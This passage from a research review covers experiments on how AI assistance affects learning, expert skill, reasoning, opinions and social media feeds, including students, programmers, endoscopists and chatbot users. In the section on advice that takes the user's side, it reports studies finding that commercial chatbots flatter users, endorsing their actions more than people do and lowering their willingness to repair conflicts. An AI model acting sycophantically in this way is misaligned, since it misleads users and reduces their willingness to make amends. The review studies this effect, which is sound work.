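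The two groups of papers address rather different questions. About 35% of the 565 papers concern attention, and the technologies they study most often are smartphones and other mobile devices. The AI papers concentrate on critical thinking, creativity and performance on particular tasks, and most do not cite the older research. Twenty years of research on phone distraction may therefore be little help in understanding what happens to people who let a chatbot draft their arguments.

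All 22 AI studies took their main measurements at a single time, and only two had any parts that lasted for weeks. Most compared people without assigning them to groups, and they relied more on self-reports than the older research did. Žnidarič and colleagues describe the idea that AI erodes higher-order thinking as a hypothesis.

Reviews of classroom trials have reached different conclusions about longer use. One large meta-analysis, which Žnidarič and colleagues discuss, found that ChatGPT helped learning overall but that the benefit tended to decline after about eight weeks. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant difference by length of use. We can't infer much from either result about someone who has used a chatbot every day for three years.

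*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better evidence is hard to get. Experiments can take the tool away but involve few people, while companies' records cover millions of users but show only work done with it. The closest evidence comes from studies in which people lost access to the AI, either because researchers removed it or because of a hospital's schedule.

### Mathematics students with two chatbots

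*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) describes the method. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. In each session, a teacher explained a topic, the students practised it with help, and then they sat an exam on similar problems without laptops, books or notes. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

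During practice, a control group had only textbooks and notes. A second group had GPT Base, which was much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same interface but had the correct solutions and hidden instructions from teachers to give hints instead of answers.

During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the control group, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the control group.

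Most students with GPT Base simply asked for the answer, and GPT Base was right only 51% of the time. This makes the cause of their exam results hard to identify, because GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base both in withholding answers and in not teaching students mistakes. The GPT Base students might have done better in the exam if the answers they copied had been correct.

Dolan reports that they also mistakenly thought they had learned as much as their classmates. The GPT Tutor students thought they had done significantly better than the others, although their exam scores only matched the control group's. Students in either group who wanted to decide sensibly how much AI to use would have relied on a false impression of its effects.

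The students took the exam at the end of the same session, so the experiment did not measure what they knew a month later. It also involved only one school, at a time when chatbots were new.

### When the answers are correct

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked American adults to solve fraction problems. Some had a GPT-5 assistant that already had each problem and its solution, which largely removed the problem of wrong answers. These participants could type "answer?" to get the correct answer. After 12 problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone.

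People who had used the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. But Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in this first experiment. To leave out people who could not do fractions, they had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass that test without knowing any mathematics. After this exclusion and an attention check, 185 of the 191 people in the AI group remained, but only 120 of the 163 in the control group, so the control group had lost many more of its weakest members.

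The second experiment excluded people based on a test they took before anyone had access to AI, and the groups then lost similar shares of people. Among the remaining 585, the AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%, a gap of 6 percentage points, down from 17. The AI group skipped slightly more problems (10% against 7%), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

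People who said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. The hints themselves may not explain the difference. People who had the assistant but did not use it solved 89%, and the assistant is unlikely to have caused that result. More capable or more determined people probably chose to work alone, and similar people may have chosen hints. The groups had done about equally well on the earlier test, but it had only three easy problems and may have missed differences in ability.

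The participants' pay did not depend on their answers, and they faced no penalty for skipping. Some may have been annoyed to lose a helpful assistant and stopped trying for a few minutes. That would be a real effect, but much less serious than losing the ability to do fractions. The experiment lasted about 15 minutes, so it could not measure how long the effect lasts.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tested 124 people on logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which some of them could get help. In each puzzle, people had to put six objects in order using five clues. The "AI" was a button that always revealed the correct position of one object, in exchange for a small deduction of points. The researchers measured how many objects people placed correctly per minute.

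Everyone got faster with practice. Between the first and last parts of the experiment, people without AI improved by 1.95 objects per minute, people who paid a higher price for help by 1.66, and people who paid a lower price by 1.32. The effect of cheap help therefore depends on the comparison:

- compared with their own earlier performance: +1.32
- compared with the improvement of people without help: 1.32 − 1.95 = −0.63

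The people who could easily get help seem to have gained less skill, though they had not lost any. The same is probably true of the Turkish students, who were learning new material. Readers told that AI "reduced" the students' ability may think the students could already solve the problems.

The evidence for the shortfall of 0.63 is weak by the usual statistical standards. Accuracy in the final part was also about equal across the groups, but people who had had cheap help were slower, taking 112 seconds per puzzle against 92 for people who had had no help. Wu and colleagues also found that the time people spent working on a puzzle before asking for help predicted improvement, while the number of times they asked did not, once the researchers had adjusted for initial ability and independent effort. People chose how long to work alone, so this is again a correlation.

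*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025) found weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, but it had 54 participants, and only 18 returned for the session in which they switched tools.

### Programmers learning a new library

Working adults may have more reason to learn than paid volunteers do. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for making a program do several things at once. Half had an AI assistant that could see their code and write a complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, then took a quiz without AI on the ideas they had just used.

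According to InfoQ (2026), programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The largest gap in scores was on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them. More than half of the programmers had at least seven years' experience, so the result is not limited to beginners.

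The time saved was small partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and identified six ways people used the assistant.

| What people did with the assistant | Number of people | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
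| Had it repeatedly check or fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked how the code worked | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The two programmers who had the assistant write code and then asked about it scored 86% on the quiz, while the four who had it write everything scored 39%. Apart from those questions, the two groups used the assistant in almost the same way. With so few people, the difference in scores may be due to who they were. The programmers chose how to use the assistant, and curious people may both ask more questions and do better in quizzes.

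The researchers told everyone to work as fast as possible, which probably encouraged people to hand the work to the assistant. The quiz followed immediately, so it did not measure what anyone remembered later. The assistant answered questions in a chat window, whereas newer coding agents can do a whole task from one instruction. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with those agents, since some of the programmers seem to have learned partly by composing questions.

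The researchers struggled to find people who would work without AI. In an early trial run, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. About a quarter did so in the next run, despite stricter instructions. The researchers had to change recruitment platforms and watch screen recordings. Studies that only ask people not to use AI may have AI users in both groups, which would make any effect look smaller than it is.

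Some evidence covers longer periods but is harder to interpret. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records looked more like AI use improved more slowly. The exception was users who had taken part in two elite competitions, the International Collegiate Programming Contest and the International Olympiad in Informatics. The best programmers may know how to use AI without skipping the practice. It is also possible that people who were already struggling turned to AI, in which case their slower progress partly caused their AI use.

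A quiz about Trio may also test a skill that matters less than it used to. In the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), programmers reported learning fewer new languages, or learning them more superficially, while getting better at designing software and directing AI agents. If their reports are accurate, they have exchanged one skill for another, much as Vygotsky expected of people who take up a new tool. But someone who directs an AI agent still has to notice when its code is wrong, and the AI group fell furthest behind on the quiz's questions about errors.

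### Doctors who already had the skill

The students and programmers were all learning something, but finding out whether people can lose a skill they already have requires studying experts. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four centres in Poland. They averaged 27.6 years' experience, and each had carried out more than 2,000 colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera.

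In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. As part of a larger trial, the software was on some days and off on others, so doctors still did some examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the software arrived. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the earlier period and in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without the software after its introduction.

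The patients in the two periods differed slightly, but some of the differences should have raised the detection rate. For instance, more of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas than women. Budzyń and colleagues still found a significant fall after adjusting for age and sex. They suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it.

An increase in the doctors' workload makes that explanation less certain. On January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may spend less time looking, and the researchers had no record of how long each doctor took to withdraw the camera, which is when doctors do most of the looking.

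With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% they had found before they had it. If doctors had only become worse at working alone, one would expect the software to make up for more of the loss. Either they had become less attentive even when using it, or something else had changed, such as the patients or the workload.

The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five women among the doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which was not a significant change. Rates fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest at the start. People who score unusually well in one period tend to score closer to the average in the next even if nothing has happened to them, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the result. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per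 examination hardly changed.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) found no decline over a much longer period. The study followed one hospital from January 2021 to December 2023, with the software in half of the examination rooms. It matched 2,356 patients examined with the software to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. In the rooms without software, doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving, and the less successful doctors showed no significant change. The study included 53 doctors, according to the journal's *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

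The two studies may conflict for several reasons. The doctors at the single hospital moved between rooms with and without the software for three years, which may have kept them in practice, though the Polish doctors also alternated. The single-hospital doctors could also have improved through ordinary experience over those three years, which would hide a small loss. Neither study included the comparison most needed here, a group of similar doctors who never used the software. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would switch between working with and without AI in an order set by chance. For now, it is unproven that routine use of AI makes experienced doctors worse at finding adenomas without it.

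### Lasting gains

Tools can also leave people more skilled than they were. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Programs of similar strength soon became widely available, and professionals began to study with them. They still had to play their matches without the programs, so their moves in those matches show their unaided skill.

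In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a strong Go program to judge more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo's victory. Players also made more previously unrecorded moves, and these were better than new moves had been in the past.

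Since all the leading players could study with the programs, there is no comparison group. A program also judged the players, so those who had memorised a program's usual openings would score well even if they did not understand them. But professional Go players had strong reasons to learn from the programs rather than rely on them, as they could not use one in a match. The Turkish students also knew they would take an exam without the tool, yet most of those with GPT Base still asked it for answers, so knowing that the tool will be gone does not seem to be enough to make people learn from it.

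Ordinary learners can gain too, at least in the short term. For *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), Pardos and Bhandari randomly assigned 274 people to receive mathematics hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, though the ChatGPT and tutor groups did not differ significantly from each other. As with GPT Tutor, people who received hints still had to do the mathematics.

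### What happens to the difference in kind

Software that marks growths during a colonoscopy is an efficiency tool. The doctor's goal is to find adenomas before, during and after using it. The software is not designed to hold the doctor's attention or change anyone's opinions. If it makes doctors less able to find adenomas without it, it is also a mind-shaping tool. Žnidarič and colleagues cite reviews that link satellite navigation to a similar effect, weaker spatial memory. So tools do not divide neatly into those that save effort and those that change the user.

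The Turkish experiment supports the same point. GPT Base and GPT Tutor had the same interface and did the same job, so anyone sorting tools into kinds would group them together. Yet GPT Base left students worse at the exam than their classmates, while GPT Tutor did not. The effect seems to depend on which parts of the work people still do themselves, as with the Vai, who became better at the particular things they did with their script.

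Someone who believes in a difference in kind can reply that changes in skill are less troubling than changes in what people want. A doctor who sees their detection rate fall still wants to find adenomas, and can ask for more practice without the software. During her year with an assistant, Ruth stopped wanting to play the viola, so she has no such reason to object. This good reply suggests that the important distinction is between kinds of change rather than kinds of tool, and a single tool may cause both kinds of change.

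The distinction is not perfectly sharp either. People who find something harder often come to want it less. In the fractions experiment, people who had relied on AI for answers skipped more problems and also got more wrong.

People also can't object to a loss of skill they don't know about. The students with GPT Base did not know that they had learned less. The Polish doctors had unaided results to look at only because the trial switched the software off on certain days. A hospital that ran it every day would see only how its doctors performed with the software, and could not tell how well they would manage if it failed.

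## Laboratory experiments on reasoning, opinion and judgment

A hospital would notice at once if its detection software stopped working, but if the software marked the wrong spots, the hospital would notice only if its doctors were still checking. Chatbot users have the same problem, since a wrong answer usually looks just like a right one. Researchers can study this in a laboratory by deciding in advance when an AI will be wrong, biased or flattering, and by choosing at random which participants use it.

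### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a wrong answer that comes easily to mind. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants worked alone, while others had a chatbot next to each puzzle that they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and argue confidently for the tempting wrong answer to the rest.

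In the first of Shaw and Nave's three experiments, 359 people attempted puzzles. Those who worked alone solved 45.8% of them. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers than those who worked alone (77% against 65%), although it was wrong about half the time. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

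Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI answer with little or no checking, so that it replaces one's own intuition and reasoning. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands one part of a problem to a tool but stays in charge of the whole, as when a shopper adds up prices on a calculator. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses this contrast to explain why generative AI reduced what students learned from mathematics problems, although by its account calculators had not.

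That would be a difference in kind between ways of using a tool, rather than between tools. A shopper can accept a calculator's total without noticing that they typed an extra zero, while some people in the experiment checked the chatbot's answers and rejected them.

Shaw and Nave also infer surrender from people's answers, without observing how they thought. Across the three experiments, with 1,372 people in total, those who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong gave its answer 73% of the time, and Shaw and Nave count all of these cases as surrender. That would include someone who had already arrived at 10 cents and asked the chatbot to confirm it.

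In the first experiment, when the chatbot was wrong, people consulted it on 53% of puzzles and followed it on 80% of those, so they accepted its wrong answer on about 42 puzzles in every 100. But they solved only about 14 fewer puzzles per 100 than people working alone. As a rough estimate, they would probably have got about two-thirds of those 42 puzzles wrong anyway.

### How often the chatbot has to be right

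Whether such a chatbot helps overall depends on how often it is right. If p is the probability that it is right, the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, is

25p − 15(1 − p) = 40p − 15

This is zero when p is 37.5%. At 50%, roughly the rate in the experiment, the chatbot raises accuracy by 5 points, and at 90% it raises it by 21. Someone who cared only about their score would therefore have been right to use a chatbot that was wrong half the time. The formula assumes that people treat the chatbot the same way however reliable it is, and that all mistakes are equally bad.

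The break-even point also depends on how well people do alone. The third experiment had 450 participants, some of whom earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and found out after each puzzle whether they were right. The table uses the unrounded results, so the break-even point for the first experiment is slightly lower, at 36%.

| Group | Solved alone | Solved when the chatbot was right | Solved when it was wrong | Break-even accuracy |
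|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third experiment, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

People with the bonus and feedback rejected wrong advice about twice as often as the others (42% against 20%). They also did much better alone, so they had less to gain from correct advice and more to lose from wrong advice. Overall they solved 63.3% of puzzles with the chatbot and 64.2% without it. That difference is too small to mean much, especially as each person did only one puzzle alone.

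In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. The time limit reduced accuracy without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under the time limit, participants who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71% of puzzles when it was right and 12% when it was wrong. Correct answers from the chatbot more than made up for the lost time, but these participants had chosen to use it and trusted AI more than those who rarely used it.

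### Whether money or feedback makes people check

Shaw and Nave gave people the bonus and the feedback together, so their experiment cannot separate the effects. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested money alone. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films that their AI system nearly always got wrong, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer.

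In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the questions without AI and 3% when they could consult it. In another, access to AI reduced the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100.

Marcoccia and colleagues then offered some people 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one, with a reminder before every question. The money made people with AI slightly more careful. They consulted it a little less, the share of questions they declined rose from 2% to 8%, and the share they got right rose from 11% to 16%. They would still have done better without the AI, since people without it got about 27% right whether or not money was at stake.

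Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation cannot explain these results because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants did not know that. Someone whose chatbot is usually right about films has good reason to trust it about a football shirt, and several newer models often answered most of these questions correctly. The finding does show that people who would otherwise have admitted ignorance stopped doing so once an answer was available, even when it appeared on the screen unrequested.

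Feedback seems to matter more than money. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had each person discuss questions about science, logic and probability with a chatbot instructed to argue either always for the truth or always for a falsehood. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the truthful chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the false one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people had not learned which kind they were talking to.

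People were slow to reject a bad adviser, even when they got feedback. In the first of the four experiments, with 123 students, a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of them on the fifth question. This result is less surprising because Jones and colleagues had picked a question each student felt unsure about. The students could tell this chatbot was often wrong, but they thought it was about as likely to be making honest mistakes as following instructions to mislead them.

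People often ask chatbots about things they can't easily check. A person who asks whether to change careers may wait years for the result, and even then will not know how the other choice would have gone.

### Why good results do not prove control

A person's results with an AI can improve while they become worse at catching its mistakes. In a hypothetical example, an AI answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and its user corrects half of the 20 mistakes, so together they get 90 right. The AI then improves to 95 and the user stops checking. Their joint score rises to 95, although the user no longer corrects any mistakes. If a later update takes the AI back to 80, their joint score also falls to 80, instead of the 90 they got when the user was checking.

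The experiment by Jones and colleagues gives some direct evidence that a chatbot's good record makes people check it less. After four correct answers, the chatbot persuaded 96% of 24 students to accept a false answer to the fifth question. After two correct and two wrong answers, it persuaded 71% of 21 students. Because the groups were so small, the true gap could be much larger or smaller.

Checking a reliable source less often can be reasonable, because checking takes time. On the goal-based account of control, someone with a reliable chatbot may have more control over getting puzzles right than someone who works alone and solves fewer than half. But that control depends on the AI staying reliable, and researchers cannot tell from test scores whether the user would notice if it became unreliable. To find out, they have to make the AI give wrong answers on purpose, as Shaw and Nave did.

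### Writing with a biased assistant

In a 2023 experiment, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Waldron (2023) reported in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people whose AI writing assistant favoured one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side. They were also more likely than people without an assistant to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

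Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on opinions more closely in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which reports two experiments with 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) describes the design in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote without help. A second group had an AI assistant that favoured testing and suggested phrases of about 24 words, which they could add by pressing the tab key. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing alone.

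People who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote without help. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so the shift came partly from writing alongside the suggestions and not only from new information.

About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, and their attitudes moved too. This suggests that reading a suggestion can influence people even if they reject it. But people chose whether to accept suggestions, so those who rejected them all may have differed from the control group in other ways.

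The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people some weeks before each of them wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with criminal convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The attitudes of people who saw the biased suggestions again moved towards the assistant's position, while the control group's attitudes did not change. Most people who saw the suggestions thought the assistant was reasonable and balanced, and denied that it had influenced them.

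Some participants received a warning about the bias before writing, and others learned of it immediately afterwards. Neither the warning nor the later disclosure reduced the shift in their attitudes. The warning may have failed because people thought they themselves would notice a bad argument.

The failure of the explanation afterwards also bears on Christman's test of autonomy. If the test extends from desires to opinions, these participants seem to have passed it, since they kept their new view after learning where the suggestions came from. But keeping it does not show that they approved of how they got it, because most did not believe that the assistant had influenced them, and people can hardly reject an influence that they think had no effect on them.

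Williams-Ceci and colleagues did not establish why participants' attitudes changed. Participants may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had just written, or inferred their opinions from their own essays. Or the arguments in the suggestions may have been fresh in their minds when they filled in the survey, in which case the effect could fade within hours.

### Reactive writing and the feeling of control

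Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied how people write with such an assistant. They interviewed 19 people straight after a session, replaying it on screen and pausing to ask what each person had been thinking. They also analysed records of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 social media experiment.

The assistant offered text whenever the writer paused for about two seconds, which is often when people are working out what to say next. One participant, a trained writer, said, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." People began to consider whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of what they themselves thought. If they accepted it, they often changed the wording or added an example from their own life but kept the main idea. Bhat and colleagues call this reactive writing.

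Most participants accepted suggestions they found acceptable, even if they would not have written them. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but ended up writing about fake news, mental health and harassment, because the critical suggestions "weren't wrong". Another read the first few suggestions carefully, then began to trust the assistant and pressed the tab key without reading to the end of the sentence.

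The records show that the assistant did little to improve efficiency. People with the assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people without it. They spent at least 37 seconds of a roughly four-minute session reading and judging its suggestions.

The assistant had a larger effect on what people wrote about. If someone had seen at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that it appeared in their essay were about four times as high, and the odds that they wrote about it in their own words were 1.65 times as high. These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it based its suggestions on what the writer had already typed, so someone who began by writing about bullying would have seen more suggestions about bullying.

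The comparison between assistants avoids that problem because the researchers in the 2023 study assigned people to them at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections and keeping in touch with family.

The people interviewed felt in control throughout because they could reject or edit any suggestion. One said, "I have my free will, I hope." But they had no say in which ideas the assistant suggested. A participant who disliked the favourable suggestions spent part of the essay arguing against them, so the assistant still influenced what that person wrote about. This supports Johnson's argument that suggestions can influence even a user who rejects them.

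Bhat and colleagues compare the assistant to the press, which also influences what people think about. Someone who reads a newspaper before writing an essay picks up its topics too, but the assistant, unlike a newspaper, interrupts people every time they stop to think. The interviews also concern the most intrusive kind of assistant. Bhat and colleagues suggest that designers could show new ideas in a sidebar and complete sentences only when the writer's direction is clear.

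### Advice that takes the user's side

A chatbot can also change what people do by agreeing with what they already think. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

In two of the experiments, people imagined being in a dispute in which an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. One version of the chatbot took their side and the other did not.

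| Experiment | How far people felt in the right, with a flattering reply | Willingness to repair the relationship, with a flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The percentages compare average ratings on a seven-point scale. In the live chat, willingness to apologise or otherwise make amends fell by about half a point. When people wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a flattering one. Neither a friendly tone nor a label saying the reply came from an AI made a significant difference to these results.

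People also rated the flattering replies as better. In the live chat, they trusted the flattering chatbot more and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. This supports Carroll and colleagues' worry about training chatbots on user ratings. Cheng and colleagues also found that commercial chatbots already endorse users' actions more often than other people do.

The experiments behind all of these figures compared flattery with disapproval and had no neutral group, partly because people often took neutral replies as agreement. Critical replies may therefore have caused some of the gap by making people doubt themselves, in which case flattery had less effect than the table suggests.

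It is also unclear who was right in the real conflicts, because participants gave the chatbot only their own side. Some may have had nothing to apologise for, and a person who becomes less willing to make peace with a bullying relative may have received good advice. In the imagined disputes, the community's verdict provides some standard, although it comes only from people who use one website. In all three experiments, people reported what they intended to do, so nobody knows how many would have apologised or used the chatbot again.

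### How the mechanisms differ

Participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments adopted the AI's answer. In Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiments they helped write an argument for an answer, and in Cheng and colleagues' the AI told them that their own answer was right. These mechanisms need different remedies.

A more accurate AI would largely solve the problem with the puzzles while it stayed accurate. It would help less with the essays, because a writer can be misled by reading ten true points on one side and none on the other. For quarrels, a chatbot would need to know what happened, which the user may be unable or unwilling to say. Feedback has the same limits. It improved people's judgment of the chatbots that Jones and colleagues tested, but no one can give a writer the correct answer on the death penalty after each paragraph.

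Some kinds of influence are also harder to notice than others. Someone who copies an answer to a puzzle knows where it came from. A writer who has rephrased a suggestion and added a story about their own family has good reason to regard the result as their own. Flattery may be the hardest to notice, because the user already held the opinion and only became surer of it. Participants often described the flattering chatbots as objective or fair.

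The experiments also differ in how far they support the idea of a mind-shaping tool. Accepting a wrong answer to a puzzle changes a belief about the price of a ball, which hardly anyone would call an important change of mind. A new view on the death penalty or a decision not to apologise to a sister is closer to what worries critics of AI. But a word processor with autocomplete is an ordinary tool for saving time, and researchers changed only its suggestions so that they supported or opposed a political position. The effect depended on the content of the suggestions as well as on the medium, contrary to McLuhan's view that content barely matters.

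### What a single session leaves open

These experiments are good evidence that the AI caused the changes, but most of them measured people's views within minutes. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found a shift of about half a point, and its importance depends on how much of it lasts. Suppose that someone uses the same biased assistant every week, that each session moves them another half point, and that a fraction r of the total shift survives until the next session. The shift then grows towards

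0.5/(1 − r)

If none of the shift survives, the person is never more than half a point from where they started. If half survives, the total shift approaches 1 point, and if 80% survives, it approaches 2.5 points, which is more than half the length of a five-point scale. The experiment is compatible with all three outcomes. The formula is too simple, since people may stop responding to arguments they have already seen or become annoyed with the assistant.

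Researchers also chose the biases, and their assistants argued for one side of one question throughout. An ordinary product may lean slightly one way on testing and another on fracking, and offer no opinion in most emails. Such slight biases would be harder to detect in an experiment, but each could reach millions of people. The chatbot that gave wrong answers to half the puzzles was also much less reliable than current products are on such puzzles. Users now encounter more of an AI's mistakes on difficult questions, where they are least able to catch them.

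Most of the experiments also gave people an assistant they had not chosen, for a task they might not have cared about. The trained writer whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed, who typed quickly to stop the suggestions from appearing, would probably turn the feature off at home, whereas the participant who accepted sentences without finishing them would probably leave it on. If so, the people who use these assistants most in ordinary life may be more open to their influence than the average participant.

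## Field trials of feeds, companions and personal advice

In field trials, people use a system in their ordinary lives for days or weeks, so researchers can detect changes that a single laboratory session would miss. Researchers have used these trials to look for changes in opinion, use that goes against people's own wishes, platforms that people feel unable to leave, and dependence on chatbots.

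### Turning a feed's algorithm off and on

In a study published in 2023, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feed to a chronological one during the 2020 US election. These users saw a substantially different mix of political posts and engaged less with the platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that related studies of Meta's platforms also found no effect on attitudes.

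If an algorithm changed people's views when they first used it, and the change lasted, an experiment that only turns it off years later might find no effect. Gauthier and colleagues therefore tested both turning the algorithm on and turning it off, in a study on X in the summer of 2023. About three-quarters of their participants were already using the algorithmic "For You" feed, which is the default, and the rest had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the study.

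The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between people who had to switch feeds and similar people who stayed where they were.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
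| Had a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second column is. Too few participants cannot explain the lack of significant results in the second column, because about 3,760 people started on the algorithmic feed and only about 1,200 on the chronological one. When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. In a group of 100 ranked from least to most conservative, that would move someone from the middle to about 55th place. Switching the algorithm on or off did not significantly change people's party loyalties or their dislike of the other side.

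Gauthier and colleagues trace the lasting effect to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists than the chronological feed did, and far fewer by news organisations. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. At the end of the study, posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common in the chronological feeds these people would have seen than in the feeds of people who had never switched. A user who tried the algorithm for a summer and then turned it off would therefore not get their old feed back.

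Nobody in the experiment did this, however. The two columns cover different people, and those who had deliberately chosen a chronological feed may have reacted differently for reasons the researchers could not measure. The researchers did show that age, education and other recorded characteristics do not explain the gap. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly changed. The result comes from one platform in one summer, and an algorithm that promoted other posts could have had a different effect or none.

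### Removing hostile posts

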